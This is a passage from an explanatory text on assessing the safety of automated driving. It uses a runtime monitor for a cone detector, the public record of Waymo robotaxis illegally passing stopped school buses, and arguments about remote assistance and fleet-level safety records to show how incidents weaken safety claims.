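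1. Before operation, the network found 2,334 cones and missed 106. The opinion about its performance therefore has a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and very little uncertainty. They then add some uncertainty by hand, because the test data may have flaws.
2. During operation, a monitor checks every frame. If the network misses at least half of the cones within a set distance, the frame counts as a violation.
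3. After every ten frames, the monitor forms an opinion from the number of good and bad frames. Ten good frames give a belief of 0.83 and an uncertainty of 0.17.
4. The method pools this opinion with the one about the network's performance, much as if the frames were further test results. If there were violations, it then moves some of the resulting belief to disbelief as a penalty.

The update rule is

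$$\omega' = \neg\omega_{\text{SPI}} \boxtimes (\omega \oplus \omega_{\text{SPI}})$$

where *ω* is the opinion about the claim and *ω*<sub>SPI</sub> is the opinion that the indicator holds. The sign ⊕ pools the two, ¬ swaps belief and disbelief, and ⊠ applies the penalty.

Herd and Heinemann tested the rule in a driving simulator. In one scene, the network missed several cones, probably because they were hidden from view. Belief in the claim dropped and then recovered slowly. In a stretch without violations, belief rose and uncertainty shrank. After a short night-time scene, some uncertainty remained because the monitor had collected too little evidence.

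The penalty is deliberately harsher than ordinary statistics would justify. If the share of belief that moves equals the disbelief in the indicator, and we ignore the uncertainty added by hand, one bad frame in ten lowers belief from 0.956 to 0.876. Adding the same ten frames to the test record would have left belief at 0.956. Raising belief from 0.876 back to 0.95 would take about 3,600 good frames.

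An assessor can therefore use the method as an alarm, but not to estimate how well the network performs. If every frame showed one cone and misses were independent, a network that performed as well as in its original test would still have a violation in about 36% of the ten-frame windows, and the repeated penalties would push belief far below 0.956. Before using the alarm, the assessor should find out how often it would go off when nothing has changed.

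The method also requires the cones' true positions, which are known in the simulator but not on a real road. Herd and Heinemann assume that successive windows are independent, although frames recorded a second apart often show the same cones. They plan to relax this assumption.

### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

The public record on Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, shows how hard it can be to tell whether a repair has worked. According to Education Week (2026), every US state requires cars in both directions to stop for a school bus that has stopped on a two-lane road without a median. The bus signals drivers to stop with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm.

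On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car without a safety operator stopped for a school bus in Atlanta, then drove around the front of the bus and along its side while students were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, learned of the incident from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) states that Waymo's cars had driven over 100 million miles by July and were adding about two million a week, and that similar incidents were highly likely to have happened already. In a safety case, the incident would weaken the claim that the car obeys the stop signals on school buses.

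In December, Waymo explained the cause to the regulator in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had a feature that kept them from impeding buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of 20 August, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September, changed how the system predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, a car that had stopped or slowed for a school bus could drive on because the software treated it as being in the way.

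This explanation does not involve a failure to see the bus or its signals. It mainly weakens the claim that updates do not make other properties worse. Separate tests of the new prediction method and the older feature might have found nothing wrong, because the behaviour came from the combination. The explanation may be incomplete. Education Week reports that Atlanta's schools have recorded nine violations by Waymo cars since May 2025, and any that happened before the August release must have had another cause.

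Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October. On 30 October the company decided on an urgent software fix, which it installed in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 5 November it also wrote to the Austin school district in Texas, assuring the district that software updates were in place. The district's reply of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (Austin ISD, 2025), lists 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. Five happened after Waymo's letter. In one of those five, a car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

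The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. The district's police chief said in WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025) that the company "did not agree with our risk assessment" and declined. The five violations weaken the claim that the company's procedures protect people while a repair is under way. They do not prove that the fix failed, because some of the cars may not have received it yet.

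In early December Waymo announced a recall of 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. It knew of 12 citations related to the behaviour, the last on 14 November, and no collisions. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its cars now performed better than human drivers in such situations.

### What followed the repair

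Education Week reports that a Waymo car in Austin drove through the opposing lane on 19 December while a child was preparing to cross to a bus with its stop arm extended. Every affected car had received the fix by then, so this incident weakens the claim that the fix was sufficient.

*Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* (School Transportation News, 2026) reports that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January. That is five more in about eight weeks. If three of those weeks were holidays, we would expect seven or eight at the earlier rate. An unchanged rate would still produce five or fewer about a quarter of the time, so the drop is only weak evidence of improvement.

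NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one of these incidents, on 12 January. The car stopped for the bus and sent a human remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The incident weakens the claim that remote assistance safely resolves uncertainty in the car's perception. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and nobody has established publicly why the car needed assistance.

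The school district had meanwhile helped Waymo collect data. In a statement in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Waymo said that the data collection covered various light patterns and conditions, and that its cars' performance had materially improved.

Wired reported in March 2026 that the district's attempt to help train the cars had not worked. Koopman cites this report when he warns that training may not fix an edge case. He speculates that the reason is related to end-to-end learning, in which one trained system handles everything from sensor input to driving. He suggests that it can be hard to find out which data would change a bad behaviour in such a system.

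The recordings may also have addressed the wrong problem. If a car drives on because it concludes that it is in the way, more images of flashing lights would not necessarily stop it. They also would not correct a remote agent's answer. The images could help if the cars sometimes misread the signals, but the public record does not establish this. The episode therefore weakens the claim that the company understood the cause well enough to choose the right data.

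On 25 March another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin while children were boarding (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*, 2026). On 9 November 2026, NHTSA said it would examine whether the 2025 fix was adequate and what had caused the later incidents. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the fix (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026).

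Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but schools close for the summer, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records and reports it. The event that Waymo lists as the first of this kind did not lead to a citation. An assessor would therefore want to know how many stopped buses the cars met in that period and how often they drove on too early.

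### Choosing a response

An assessor often has to respond to incidents before anyone knows their cause. For example, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the final report on the Austin incidents to take 12 to 24 months. The assessor's options suit different kinds of problem.

| Response | When it can help | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the operating domain | The danger occurs only in conditions that the car or its operator can recognise | Tests showing that the restriction takes effect in time, including when conditions change during a trip |
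| Add redundant sensing | One sensor misses people whom another could detect | Recordings that show how often both miss the same person, and the rate of false alarms |
| Use remote assistance | The car can wait safely for an answer | Rates of missing requests, late answers and wrong answers |
| Retrain and retest | The developer knows the cause, and different training could remove it | New recordings kept out of training, a repeat of the older tests, and results from the road |
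| Withdraw the system | No available restriction or repair controls a serious danger | A comparison with whatever would replace the system, and a revised argument before it returns |

A restriction can work even if nobody understands the cause. The pause that Austin's school district requested could have been enforced with a clock, though it would have stopped service for more than eight hours every school day. Other limits are harder to enforce. Koopman and Widen argue that a driverless car has to keep itself within its operating domain and respond safely if an unforeseen event forces it outside. If the invented company restricted its car to dry weather, it would need to show what the car does when rain starts during a journey.

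Regulators can also impose restrictions. The Albanian news site Albeu reports in *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026) that California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways in November 2026, after some had entered sections closed for roadworks.

Redundant sensing would help if the hypothetical car's camera missed a person in a yellow cape. It would have done little to prevent the behaviour in Waymo's recall report, where the car responded to the bus and then drove on.

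Withdrawal can also cause harm. If the invented company switched off automatic braking because the detector misses people in yellow capes, the car would no longer brake automatically for anyone. People in yellow capes would benefit only if drivers had become less attentive because they relied on automatic braking, so the assessor needs evidence of how much drivers rely on it.

### When remote assistance can work

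In his essay on edge cases, Koopman argues that robotaxis cannot currently operate in general use without remote assistants. He sets four conditions for relying on them:

1. The car has to know when to ask for help.
2. The assistant needs to understand the situation, which may include events before the request, such as a "road closed" sign that the car passed a quarter of a mile earlier.
3. The assistant needs enough time and control over the car to resolve the problem. Understanding a complex scene can take tens of seconds or longer.
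4. The company has to keep dangerous mistakes by assistants acceptably rare through training, qualification and monitoring, because the car often has no way to correct them.

The first condition matters most because an assistant can't resolve a request the car never sends. Suppose the cars send a request in 90% of the dangerous situations they can't handle alone, and assistants resolve 99% of those requests. About 11% of the situations remain dangerous. If the assistants made a tenth as many mistakes, about 10% would still remain dangerous. If the cars instead sent a request in 99% of the situations, about 2% would remain dangerous.

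On 12 January the Waymo car requested help but received the wrong answer. In the behaviour described in the recall report, the car determined that it should proceed, and Waymo mentions no request for help. A log of requests would not include such cases, so to measure how often cars fail to request help, reviewers have to examine drives without requests.

Koopman also wants companies to plan for many cars needing help at once, for example during a power cut. Testing assistants on one request at a time would not show how long cars would wait in that situation.

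Remote assistance would not suit the invented car's emergency braking, because the car would pass or hit the pedestrian before an assistant could understand the scene.

### Whether a good fleet record outweighs a surprise

Supporters of robotaxis can argue that a few alarming incidents should not outweigh the whole record. Waymo says its cars have 80% fewer injury crashes and 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Education Week reports that human drivers illegally pass school buses an estimated 42 million times a year. Austin's school district has recorded thousands of violations in one school year, the vast majority by human drivers, according to School Bus Fleet. If Waymo's figures are right, replacing its cars with human drivers could lead to more injuries.

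These counts do not show whether Waymo's cars or human drivers do better around school buses. Suppose Austin's cameras recorded 6,000 violations, and Waymo's cars committed 24 of them, or 0.4%. Waymo's cars did worse than human drivers if they made up less than 0.4% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, and better if they made up more. An assessor would need to know their share of those vehicles before accepting Waymo's claim to outperform people in this situation.

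Koopman argues in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that improving safety on average is not enough. He imagines that self-driving cars cut road deaths in the United States from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that every victim is a child in a school-zone crosswalk, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. He calls this pattern a risk hot spot. He proposes that a car should have to meet several constraints, and that doing well on one would not make up for failing another. The car should be no worse than human drivers on average, it should not substantially increase the risk to any identifiable group, and it should obey the rules of the road unless there is a good reason not to.

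The thought experiment mainly concerns what the public would accept. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths could still prefer the world with 10,000. Koopman makes a stronger point about evidence when he writes that no company yet has enough data for a statistically credible conclusion about fatality rates. Updates make the past record even less useful, since Waymo's first 100 million miles could not have revealed a problem that appeared only with the August release.

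A good fleet record therefore supports keeping the cars in service, but it doesn't justify leaving a known fault unrepaired. NHTSA, the regulator, already separates these two decisions to some extent. Koopman and Widen note that it looks for a specific problem behind a pattern of incidents and has not historically considered a vehicle's net risk compared with human drivers. A company can also keep its fleet running and restrict it only where the fault matters, for example near schools at the start and end of the school day.

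The same applies to the invented car. If its automatic braking prevents 1,000 collisions a year but fails for everyone in a yellow cape, the developer has a good reason to leave the braking on. But the prevented collisions are not evidence that the detector reports 99% of people in yellow rainwear, so the developer has to mark that claim as false until a repaired version passes new tests.
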